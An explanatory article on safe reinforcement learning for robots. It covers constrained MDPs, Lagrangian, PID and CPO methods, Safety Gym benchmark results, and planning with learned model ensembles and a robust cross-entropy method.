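# Safe reinforcement learning from few interactions by planning with a learned model and imitating the plans

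## What does it mean to learn a safe policy from few interactions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes in response, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action served the task. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning has produced controllers for walking robots and racing drones, and programs that play Go at a superhuman level.

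An agent that has not yet learned what is dangerous will sometimes do dangerous things. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training while people work nearby. Most researchers avoid this danger by training in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody. But some tasks have no simulator that matches reality closely enough, so the agent has to learn in the real world. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do that without unacceptable harm. In one approach, the agent learns to predict the effects of its actions, uses those predictions to plan safe actions, and trains a fast controller to copy the plans.

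### A robot, a goal and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot must do a job in a cluttered space. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. In the Goal task, a standard test, the robot must reach a marked circle. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The floor also has hazards, which are circular zones that the robot can drive through without physical resistance.

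The *state* is where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and where the goal and hazards are at a given moment. The robot has only sensor readings of the state. An *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each actuator, and each action taken in the environment counts as one *interaction*, or environment step. The *reward* is a small bonus for progress towards the goal and a larger one for reaching it. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action, and learning means adjusting that rule.

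Separately from the reward, the environment returns a *safety cost* of 1 for each step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 for every other step. Safety Gym shuffles the layout at the start of each episode, so memorising one safe route does not help. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on software that is still maintained and added robots and tasks, but kept the Goal task and its hazards.

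### The constrained Markov decision process

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard, but it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and is fined for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable number of collisions, and the algorithm finds a way to stay within it. Lagrangian methods, for instance, raise the penalty until collisions fall to the accepted level.

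The usual formal statement is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history. For a policy π, let J_r(π) be the expected total reward over an episode and J_c(π) the expected total safety cost:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]$$

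The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where d is the *cost limit*, a number that the designer chooses. The expectation is an average over everything random in the environment and in the policy. Many papers also give later steps less weight than earlier ones, and a CMDP may have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. In their experiments Ray and colleagues used a single cost and set d = 25.

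### A limit on the average is not a ban

With 1,000 steps in an episode, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend an average of 2.5% of its time in hazards. Two very different policies could meet this limit. Policy A clips the edge of a hazard for 25 steps in every episode. Policy B avoids hazards in 39 out of 40 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the other episode inside one. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both satisfy the constraint and are equally safe by the CMDP's definition. That may be acceptable if the hazard represents a wet floor, but neither policy is acceptable if it represents a staircase.

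Real training runs produce such lopsided averages too. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained several algorithms on the Point robot's Goal task and then ran test episodes. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within the cost limit, had a mean cost of 42.6 per episode. The worse half of its episodes averaged 85.2, so the better half had a cost of zero, which means the robot touched no hazards in those episodes. The sample was small, with ten test episodes for each of three training runs, but the mean describes neither half. They also compare two paths with similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with never more than three in a row, and argue that the longer run is more harmful.

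Some constraints are stricter. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) requires J_c(π) = 0. Since the cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an intermediate constraint, under which the total cost must stay below a threshold with probability 1. With a threshold of 25, policy A passes and policy B fails. A constraint can also apply to each step separately. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), avoiding accidents calls for this kind of limit, while a limit over the whole episode suits quantities such as energy use.

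A tight enough limit on expected cost can also limit the probability that an episode contains any violation. Every episode with a violation adds at least 1 to the count of unsafe steps, so if the expected count is at most δ, the probability of any violation is also at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this relation into the cost function. To guarantee that 95% of episodes will be free of violations, a designer could set d = 0.05, which is 500 times lower than the limit in Safety Gym. However, a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected cost. A policy that enters a hazard in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for 300 steps easily meets the 95% requirement, but its expected cost is 3.

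### Two prices of learning

Training requires environment steps, which take time and wear out the machine, and it leads to safety violations, which can break things or hurt people. The total number of unsafe steps is the number of environment steps multiplied by the *cost rate*, the average cost per step over all of training. Ray and colleagues trained their Point agents for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A run that stayed at the permitted cost rate of 0.025 throughout would still include 250,000 steps inside hazards. This does not matter in a simulator, but it would rule the method out for most purposes on a physical robot.

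Total violations are the number of steps multiplied by the violations per step, so cutting the number of steps reduces violations as long as the rate does not rise. The rate, however, varies a great deal between methods that use the same amount of experience. Liu and colleagues compared three planners on the Goal task, all of which learned to predict the robot's motion in the same way. Over the first 10,000 steps, their own planner, designed to allow for errors in the predictions, had 16 violations. The other two had 184 and 169, more than ten times as many. Even the highest of these rates, under 2%, is below the 2.5% that Safety Gym's usual limit permits, so that limit would not have distinguished the three planners. On a more crowded layout, Liu and colleagues' planner had 231 violations, and the other two had 746 and 601.

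An algorithm can also have a low cost rate and still waste many training steps. In the Goal-task experiments of Eckel and colleagues, CPO spent about 1 training step in 100 in a hazard, while SAC-Lag, which adjusts a penalty during training, spent about 6 in 100. But after 10 million steps CPO had hardly learned the task, with an average reward of −0.36 against 25.73 for SAC-Lag. A robot that barely moves has few accidents but doesn't learn to reach the goal. The cost rate and the number of training steps therefore mean little unless the reward is reported with them.

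### Safe when?

A constraint must also specify when it applies. The weakest requirement is that the policy be safe *after training*. Engineers train the agent wherever they can and release the finished policy only if its cost in test episodes is under the limit. This suits simulators, where unsafe behavior during training doesn't matter. But as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out, a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it collects experience.

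Safety *throughout training* means respecting the constraint in every episode, including the earliest ones, when the agent has almost no experience. Results after training are a poor guide to it. Eckel and colleagues also ran a simpler navigation task with a cost limit of 5, on which SAC-Lag averaged a cost of 3.32 in the final test and CPO averaged 6.98. Yet SAC-Lag was less safe than CPO during the middle third of training, when its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, measured as a share of the episode, was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for CPO.

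An average over the whole of training can mislead in the same way. If the first 200 of 10,000 episodes each have a cost of 500 and the rest each have a cost of 10, the average is 19.8. That is under the limit of 25, even though the cost was 20 times the limit in each of the first 200 episodes. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore treats constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training as a separate problem, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications that need a constraint at every step.

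The hardest demand is safety *while learning in deployment*, when the agent's policy keeps changing as it works among people and property. Engineers can test a fixed policy at length before releasing it, but *Position* (2026), which holds that deployed agents should keep learning, argues that the world changes, so a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to step in and repair it, and both carry risks. That is a fair objection, but it does not make a changing policy safe. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that existing safety results rest on assumptions that may fail after an update to the agent or a change in its surroundings. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, still lists continual online learning that preserves its guarantees among the open challenges.

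### Learning with a model, planning and imitation

*Model-free* reinforcement learning adjusts the policy directly from the rewards and costs the agent has experienced, without predicting the environment's next states. Much of its appeal is that it needs little prior knowledge. Schoellig and colleagues describe the model-free methods best suited to control as typically "extremely data hungry" and without any safety guarantees. The need for data is itself a safety problem, because standard model-free methods that keep no memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn from them. Ray and colleagues observed this, and therefore singled out memory-based and model-based methods as especially interesting.

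*Model-based* reinforcement learning adds a *learned dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the Point robot, the model would take the robot's position, speed and motor commands and predict where it will be one step later. Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning, in which every environment step supplies one training example, whether or not the robot was near a goal. Liu and colleagues trained four such networks for the Point robot, together called an *ensemble*, each on 80% of the data. Where the networks disagree, the agent probably has too little experience to trust any of them. They also trained a separate classifier to predict which states incur a cost. Researchers usually call a dynamics model a *world model* when it works in a compressed state that it has itself learned, for example from camera images.

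The agent can use its model to plan ahead through *model predictive control*, or MPC. A planner uses the model to search for a good short sequence of actions, the robot executes only the first, and the planner starts again from the state that actually results. Replanning at every step keeps small prediction errors from building up unnoticed. The planner can also apply a safety constraint during the search by discarding any sequence that the model predicts will cross a hazard. Liu and colleagues planned eight steps ahead with the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. With 500 sequences per round, about eight rounds and four networks, choosing one real action can require about 128,000 predictions.

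*Imitation*, or distillation, moves that work to training, before the policy has to act. The planner, as the teacher, supplies pairs of states and chosen actions, and a neural network, the learner, trains to reproduce the action from the state. The finished policy then chooses each action with one pass through the network instead of a search. Schoellig and colleagues give speed and a constant running time as the main practical reasons for approximating MPC in this way. They also report that only a few applications have run on hardware, and that satisfying the constraints despite the learner's copying errors is a separate research question.

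The agent gathers experience and fits a dynamics model and a cost predictor to it. A planner searches the model for action sequences with high reward and acceptable predicted cost, and a policy learns to imitate the planner's choices. Acting in the environment produces new data, which improve the model for the next round.

The learned model should reduce the number of environment steps needed, since the agent can try out actions in the model instead. The constrained planner should reduce violations, since it can reject a dangerous sequence of actions before the robot executes it. Imitating the planner should produce a policy that is fast enough to use. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, because the planner can be wrong wherever its model is wrong, and the imitating policy can make mistakes that the planner did not. For example, Liu and colleagues tested a learned model with a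 constrained planner but no imitation, so a policy trained to imitate their planner could have a different number of violations from the 16 they report.

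## How does model-free constrained learning work, and why does it need so much experience?

Model-free constrained methods train a policy without a learned dynamics model, a planner or imitation. Most are Lagrangian methods, which penalize unsafe behavior and adjust the penalty until the policy meets the safety limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead solves a small constrained optimization problem at every update. Both approaches usually need millions of environment steps.

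### The Lagrangian method

Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy network. A Lagrangian method combines reward and safety cost in one objective,

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where the multiplier λ is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of cost. At λ = 0 the agent ignores safety. At λ = 2, a step inside a hazard cancels two units of reward.

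Each round of training starts with a batch of episodes under the current policy, from which the algorithm estimates the average reward and cost. It then holds λ fixed and changes the policy a little, in the direction that most improves reward minus priced cost:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla J_r(\theta) - \lambda \nabla J_c(\theta)\big)$$

Here η is a step size and ∇ denotes a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Finally the algorithm updates the price:

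$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_c(\theta) - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight increases after a batch that exceeds the limit and decreases after one that stays under it, at a rate set by K_I.

This last rule makes the multiplier lag behind the policy. Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01, the policy has a cost of 75 per episode, and λ = 2 would hold it at the limit. λ then rises by 0.5 per round, so starting from zero it takes four rounds to reach 2, all of them over the limit. The policy needs more updates to change its behaviour, and λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above 25. By the time the cost is down to 25, λ is well above 2, so the cost keeps falling and the agent gives up reward. λ then shrinks until the cost is back at 25, but by that point it is too low, and the cost overshoots again.

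In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in most Safety Gym environments. The multiplier is a running sum of past excess cost, which control engineers call integral control, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Proofs that the method converges to a policy within the limit have assumed that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against treating a Lagrangian method as a hard safety filter, and says that physical systems often still need separate safeguards during training.

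### The PID correction

A larger K_I makes the multiplier respond faster, and in Stooke and colleagues' experiments it did shrink the oscillations. But on a hard task for a four-legged robot, a K_I of 0.1 made the penalty swing between its extremes, and the robot ended up with less reward. Stooke and colleagues instead added two terms from the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard tool of control engineering:

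$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

The integral term I is the old running sum. The proportional term Δ = J_c − d is the current excess, so it raises the penalty as soon as the cost crosses the limit and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20 with a limit of 25, this term raises λ before the cost exceeds the limit.

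In tests on four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training for every K_I below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the paper's example. Both terms made training follow the limit more closely, but the limit was loose. On the hard four-legged task, it was 200 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and the runs lasted more than 40 million steps, so a run that never exceeded the limit could still contain 8 million unsafe steps.

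The benefit may also depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after much tuning. With a wheeled robot on the Goal task, the mean cost per episode during training was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had a cost of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. The paper's own method, also model-free, reduced the mean to 0.22 with almost the same task reward, so it is possible to keep the cost low without a model.

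### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which is designed to work out the right penalty from scratch at each update, rather than carry one over from the last, so that every policy during training roughly satisfies the constraint.

It does this by considering only small changes. The *trust region* is the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. Finding the best safe policy in this region exactly is intractable, as *CSPO* (2026) explains, so CPO approximates. For a change x in the parameters, it solves

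$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

where π_k is the current policy, g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. The first condition is the *linearised constraint*, which treats the cost as a straight-line function of the change. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the update may add at most 5 to the predicted cost. If the current cost is 30, the update must remove at least 5. When no change inside the trust region removes enough, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that should reduce the cost most. It then shortens the proposed step, if necessary, until estimates from the batch satisfy the constraint.

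Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far an exact trust-region update can miss:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in the worst state. With the values from their experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the bound is d plus about 5,600 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 200, so for a limit of 10 the bound is uninformative once ε is above roughly 0.034.

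The algorithm used in practice is further from the theorem because it relies on linear approximations and estimates from a finite batch. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin. They trained a network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task) and added that probability to the cost. This network is not a dynamics model because it doesn't predict the next state.

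In simulations with a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian baseline usually reached the limit in the end but exceeded it along the way. In one case the ant stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 rounds of 100,000 steps each, or 35 million steps. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could. A long safe period was no evidence that the next new skill would be safe. Fixed penalties did even worse on that task. With a penalty of 1 the ant incurred massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

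### The Safety Gym comparison

The Safety Gym benchmark tested these claims on harder tasks. Besides Point, it has a wheeled robot called Car and a four-legged one called Doggo. Each robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with two densities of obstacles, which makes 18 constrained environments. The obstacles include fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Another nine environments have no obstacles, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task at all.

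Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. They compared CPO with TRPO and PPO, two unconstrained algorithms that limit how far each update moves the policy, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The table shows averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, as percentages of unconstrained PPO's result.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
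|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

CPO kept most of the reward but also more than half of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost two thirds or more of the reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned 0% of the unconstrained reward and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5%. CPO earned 55% with Doggo, but with slightly more excess cost than unconstrained PPO.

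This contradicted the earlier result in CPO's favour. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than those used in others' tests of it. They also left out the danger predictor that Achiam and colleagues used as a margin, and they caution that their hand-tuning may not show any method at its best. In later Goal-task experiments by Eckel and colleagues, CPO failed in the opposite way, with few hazard steps during training but hardly any reward. The ranking of the two approaches evidently depends a good deal on the implementation.

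Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) report in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that Safety Gym is no longer maintained and that most current research uses its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Ji and colleagues added two robots, a racing car and an ant, and new tasks that include running under a speed limit. The suite also has camera-based tasks, tasks for several agents, and a pair of robotic hands that a graphics processor can simulate in many copies at once. An accompanying library has 16 algorithms, so researchers need not write their own baselines. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking excessively, so costs from the old and new suites are not strictly comparable.

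### Where the steps go

PPO, TRPO and CPO are *on-policy* methods, which means that they learn only from what the current policy has just done. Their updates use gradients averaged over the states and actions that this policy produces. After an update, the old episodes come from a different policy. They can in principle be used to estimate the new policy's cost, but this is hard to do reliably and gets harder as the two policies move apart. On-policy methods therefore use a batch for one round of updates, discard it and collect another. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for Point and Car, so 10 million steps allowed only about 333 rounds.

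Even with a limit of 10 unsafe steps per episode, stricter than Safety Gym's usual 25, a run of 10 million steps in 1,000-step episodes may include 100,000 unsafe steps without any episode exceeding the limit. A physical robot taking 50 actions a second would need about 56 hours of continuous operation for such a run, including 33 minutes in a hazard.

Reducing the total to 100 unsafe steps without shortening the training would require a limit of 0.01 per episode. But a stricter limit makes unsafe steps rarer, and on-policy methods learn about them from the current batch. If one episode in a hundred contains an unsafe step, a batch of 30 episodes has none about 74% of the time, so most updates would have no fresh example of what leads to one. Larger batches would help, but they use even more environment steps.

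*Off-policy* methods avoid much of the waste by keeping old data. The best-known constrained version is SAC-Lagrangian, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with an algorithm called soft actor-critic. It stores each step in a memory, the replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. Such a record remains a valid example of how the environment responds, whichever policy chose the action. From these records the algorithm trains a *critic*, a network Q_c(s, a) that estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s. The training target for each record is

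$$c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

where c is the recorded cost, s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action that the *current* policy would take there. A second critic does the same for reward. One unsafe step can thus contribute to many updates, long after the policy has changed.

The target contains the critic's own estimate, so errors can spread. If the critic underestimates the danger of a state, that error passes into the estimates for the states that lead there. The policy then learns to favour actions that look safe only because the critic's estimates are wrong. Latyshev and colleagues describe SAC-Lagrangian as more sample-efficient than CPO but subject to this bias and without formal safety guarantees. They describe PPO-Lagrangian as steadier but needing more data.

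Reusing data doesn't make exploration safe, either. In Eckel and colleagues' Goal-task runs, SAC-Lagrangian spent 6% of its training steps, or some 600,000 steps, in hazards. The replay buffer lets an agent learn more from each accident, but the agent would need a dynamics model to predict the result of an action it has not tried.

### When experience is cheap

These numbers matter much less in a simulator, where violations do no damage. A fast simulator can also run many copies of a robot at once, so months of experience take far less time to collect.

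Model-free learning needs only rewards, costs and a way to run episodes. Control-based methods for safe exploration usually also need an accurate model of the machine or hand-crafted safety functions, as Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Model-free learning has no learned dynamics model whose errors could mislead the policy, and the trained network chooses an action without search. If steps are easy to collect, an engineer has little reason to accept the complications of a learned model just to reduce the number of steps.

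A Caltech team used this approach in 2026 with a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and a small Crazyflie drone. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that they trained the policies in simulation and ran them on the robots without further training. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl. Its walking constraints covered the height and tilt of its body and the position of its weight over its feet. The drone had to fly between changing targets while some obstacles moved at random and others came towards it. To prepare the policies for the real robots, the team varied the simulated conditions, including friction and sensor errors for the humanoid, and drag and command delays for the drone.

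Their algorithm, RSGF-RL (for "robust safe gradient flow"), resembles CPO in that it solves a small constrained problem at each update. Write V for the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, so that a negative V is safe. The algorithm picks the parameter change ξ closest to the direction that most improves the reward, subject to

$$\alpha V + \nabla V^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\xi\|^2 \le 0$$

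where α and β are positive constants. A policy far below the limit has room to move. A policy at the limit must choose a direction that lowers the cost, by a margin that grows with the size of the step.

On the simulated squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar reward. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the team chose the penalty well, but the right value depended heavily on the task. On hardware, the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The plotted violation rates come from simulated training, so the hardware runs show that transfer can work but not how often it would fail.

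RSGF-RL also comes with a guarantee for the training period. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the expected cost stays within a small margin of the limit through a chosen number of updates. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. The proof requires the cost to change smoothly with the policy's parameters, small enough update steps, and a solution to the constrained problem at every update. It also requires enough fresh episodes per update, at least

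$$N \ge \frac{2\,n\,B^2 \log(4n/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where n is the number of policy parameters, B bounds each component of the gradient estimate from one episode, ε is the tolerated sampling error and δ̄ is the probability of failure per update. To be 90% sure over 100 updates, δ̄ must be 0.001. For a small network with 10,000 parameters, with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula then asks for about 35 million episodes *per update*.

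No one trains that way, including this team. They state that their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size, and that they have no tight figures for the bias of their estimates. They also report that the policies were safer in practice than the theorem guarantees. The evidence that these robots are safe therefore comes from the test results, not the theorem.

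Even if every condition of the theorem were met, it would cover only the training environment, which here is the simulator. Varying the simulation is meant to make the training carry over to the real robot, but Magliano and colleagues object that this kind of randomisation gives no sound theoretical guarantee of safety. If the real robot meets a surface or load outside the simulated range, engineers can improve the simulator and train again. But if they can't simulate the problem well enough, the robot has to learn from real steps, and taking 10 million of them is rarely practical.

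## How does an agent plan safe actions with a model it has learned?

An agent limited to a few thousand real steps has to do most of its trial and error inside a learned model. This works as long as the model's predictions are right, but a planner that searches hundreds or thousands of action sequences for a high reward also tends to find ones whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. Much of the research is therefore about planning with a model that is only partly reliable.

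### The loop

On the Goal task, the robot of Liu and colleagues first takes 5,000 random steps to collect data. The algorithm, which involves no imitation, then repeats four steps:

1. Fit several dynamics models to all the data collected so far.
2. Fit a cost predictor to the same data.
3. Run an episode. At every step, search for the best sequence of eight actions, execute the first one, and record the new state and its safety cost.
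4. Add the episode to the data.

Nothing protects the robot during the random steps, because it has no model yet. Liu and colleagues consider some early violations inevitable for an agent without prior knowledge, and suggest that the first unsafe examples could come from historical records or a simulator. They also made prediction easier by replacing the robot's simulated lidar readings with relative coordinates of surrounding objects. A physical robot would need a perception system to supply those coordinates.

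### The ensemble

For a given state s and action a, the average prediction and the disagreement of the B networks in the ensemble are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f_b(s,a), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(f_b(s,a)-\mu\big)^2$$

If four networks predict that the robot will move 9, 10, 10 and 11 cm, the standard deviation σ is 0.7 cm. If they predict 2, 10, 10 and 18 cm, the average is the same but σ is 5.7 cm. The disagreement is an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Randomness in the environment, such as a gust of wind, causes a separate kind of uncertainty that more data cannot remove. Some ensembles cover both kinds by having each network output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single prediction.

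Disagreement between the networks works as a warning because their predictions converge where data are plentiful but can differ where data are sparse. However, it is not a reliable bound on the error, because the networks can all make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the data, so any two networks shared at least three quarters of their training examples.

Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty estimate with every prediction, are a common alternative. According to Liu and colleagues, this method works well on simple tasks with few dimensions but scales poorly to larger ones and struggles with abrupt changes in the dynamics.

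### Learning a cost from few unsafe examples

The cost predictor has to learn from data with far more safe examples than unsafe ones. If 2% of the recorded steps are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 98% of the time but detects no unsafe states. Liu and colleagues used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and handles such imbalance fairly well. They also stored safe and unsafe examples separately so they could cap the ratio between them in training.

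*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict collisions in simulated driving, and gives recorded collisions 20 times the normal weight because they are rare. The network can also learn that braking predicts a crash, since drivers mostly brake hard when they are already in danger. A planner that relied on this network would avoid braking. *SAFER* therefore adds a training penalty whenever increasing the braking in a recorded sequence raises the predicted risk.

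Safety is easier to learn from a graded signal than from a yes-or-no label. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained a network to predict the distance to the nearest hazard. Every recorded step then provides information about safety, even if nothing went wrong. However, the robot's sensors must be able to measure that distance.

### The cross-entropy method

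Most of these planners search with the *cross-entropy method*. For the Point robot, a plan of eight steps with two motor commands each is a list of 16 numbers. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting mean and variance for each of the 16 numbers.
2. Draw 500 plans from the corresponding normal distributions.
3. Run each plan through the learned model and add up the predicted rewards.
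4. Keep the 12 best plans, called the *elites*.
5. Replace the means and variances with those of the elites.
6. Repeat from step 2, for at most eight rounds or until the elites are nearly identical, and return the best plan.

The method needs only a score for each plan, so it works even when the score jumps, as a yes-or-no safety cost does. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a widely used related method, gives the better elites more weight in step 5.

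The simplest way to add safety is to subtract a large penalty from a plan's score for every predicted violation. Liu and colleagues explain why this can fail near a hazard. If only 5 of the 500 sampled plans are safe, the method still keeps 12 elites, so at least 7 of them are unsafe, however large the penalty. The new mean shifts towards the unsafe plans, and the next round may contain even fewer safe ones.

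### The robust version

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the constraint separately from the reward. Their method searches over policies and limits the expected cost. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to action sequences and replaced the expected cost with a worst case over the ensemble. They score a plan X by

$$r(X) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s^b_{t+1}), \qquad c(X) = \sum_{t} \beta^t \max_{b}\, c(s^b_{t+1})$$

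where s^b is the state that network b predicts, and γ = 0.98 and β = 0.4 give later steps less weight. The reward is an average over the networks, but a single network that predicts a violation is enough to give a step a cost of 1.

This *robust cross-entropy method* changes only the choice of elites. It discards every plan with a predicted violation and keeps the 12 with the highest reward from the rest, or all of them if there are fewer than 12. If no plan remains, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. In the example with 5 safe plans, the new mean would depend only on those 5.

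Suppose an ensemble of five models evaluates two plans. Plan A has a predicted reward of 4, and all five models predict that it is safe. Plan B has a predicted reward of 7, but one model predicts a violation. With a penalty of 10 on the average cost, plan B loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 and scores 5, so the planner picks B. A penalty above 15 would make it pick A, but if plan B's reward were 10, the penalty would have to exceed 30. The worst-case rule discards plan B because one model predicts a violation, so it picks A whatever B's reward is.

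One mistaken model can make the planner reject a good plan. If each of five models wrongly predicted a violation for 5% of safe plans, independently of the others, the planner would reject about 23% of safe plans. The formula can also count more unsafe steps than any single model predicts. If one model predicts a violation only at step 2 and another only at step 5, the sum includes two unsafe steps.

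Five models may equally be too few. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also require a policy to be safe in every one of a set of sampled models. They use a theorem on how many samples M make it likely, with probability at least 1 − δ, that at least one lies within a distance ζ of the true dynamics:

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

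Here n is the number of state dimensions, B now bounds how far the true dynamics depart from a prior guess, and φ(ζ) grows as the required accuracy increases. With the illustrative values n = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and found that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. A handful of networks may therefore work well, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

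### When no plan looks safe

When the planner falls back to the plan with the lowest cost, the robot still acts on a plan that the model predicts to be unsafe. Because β is 0.4, a violation on the next step has a cost of 1 and one on the eighth step has a cost of 0.0016, so the fallback favours plans that delay the violation. This is sensible because the planner will search again at the next step and may find a safe plan. However, the published algorithm returns the elite with the highest reward, which may not be the one with the lowest cost.

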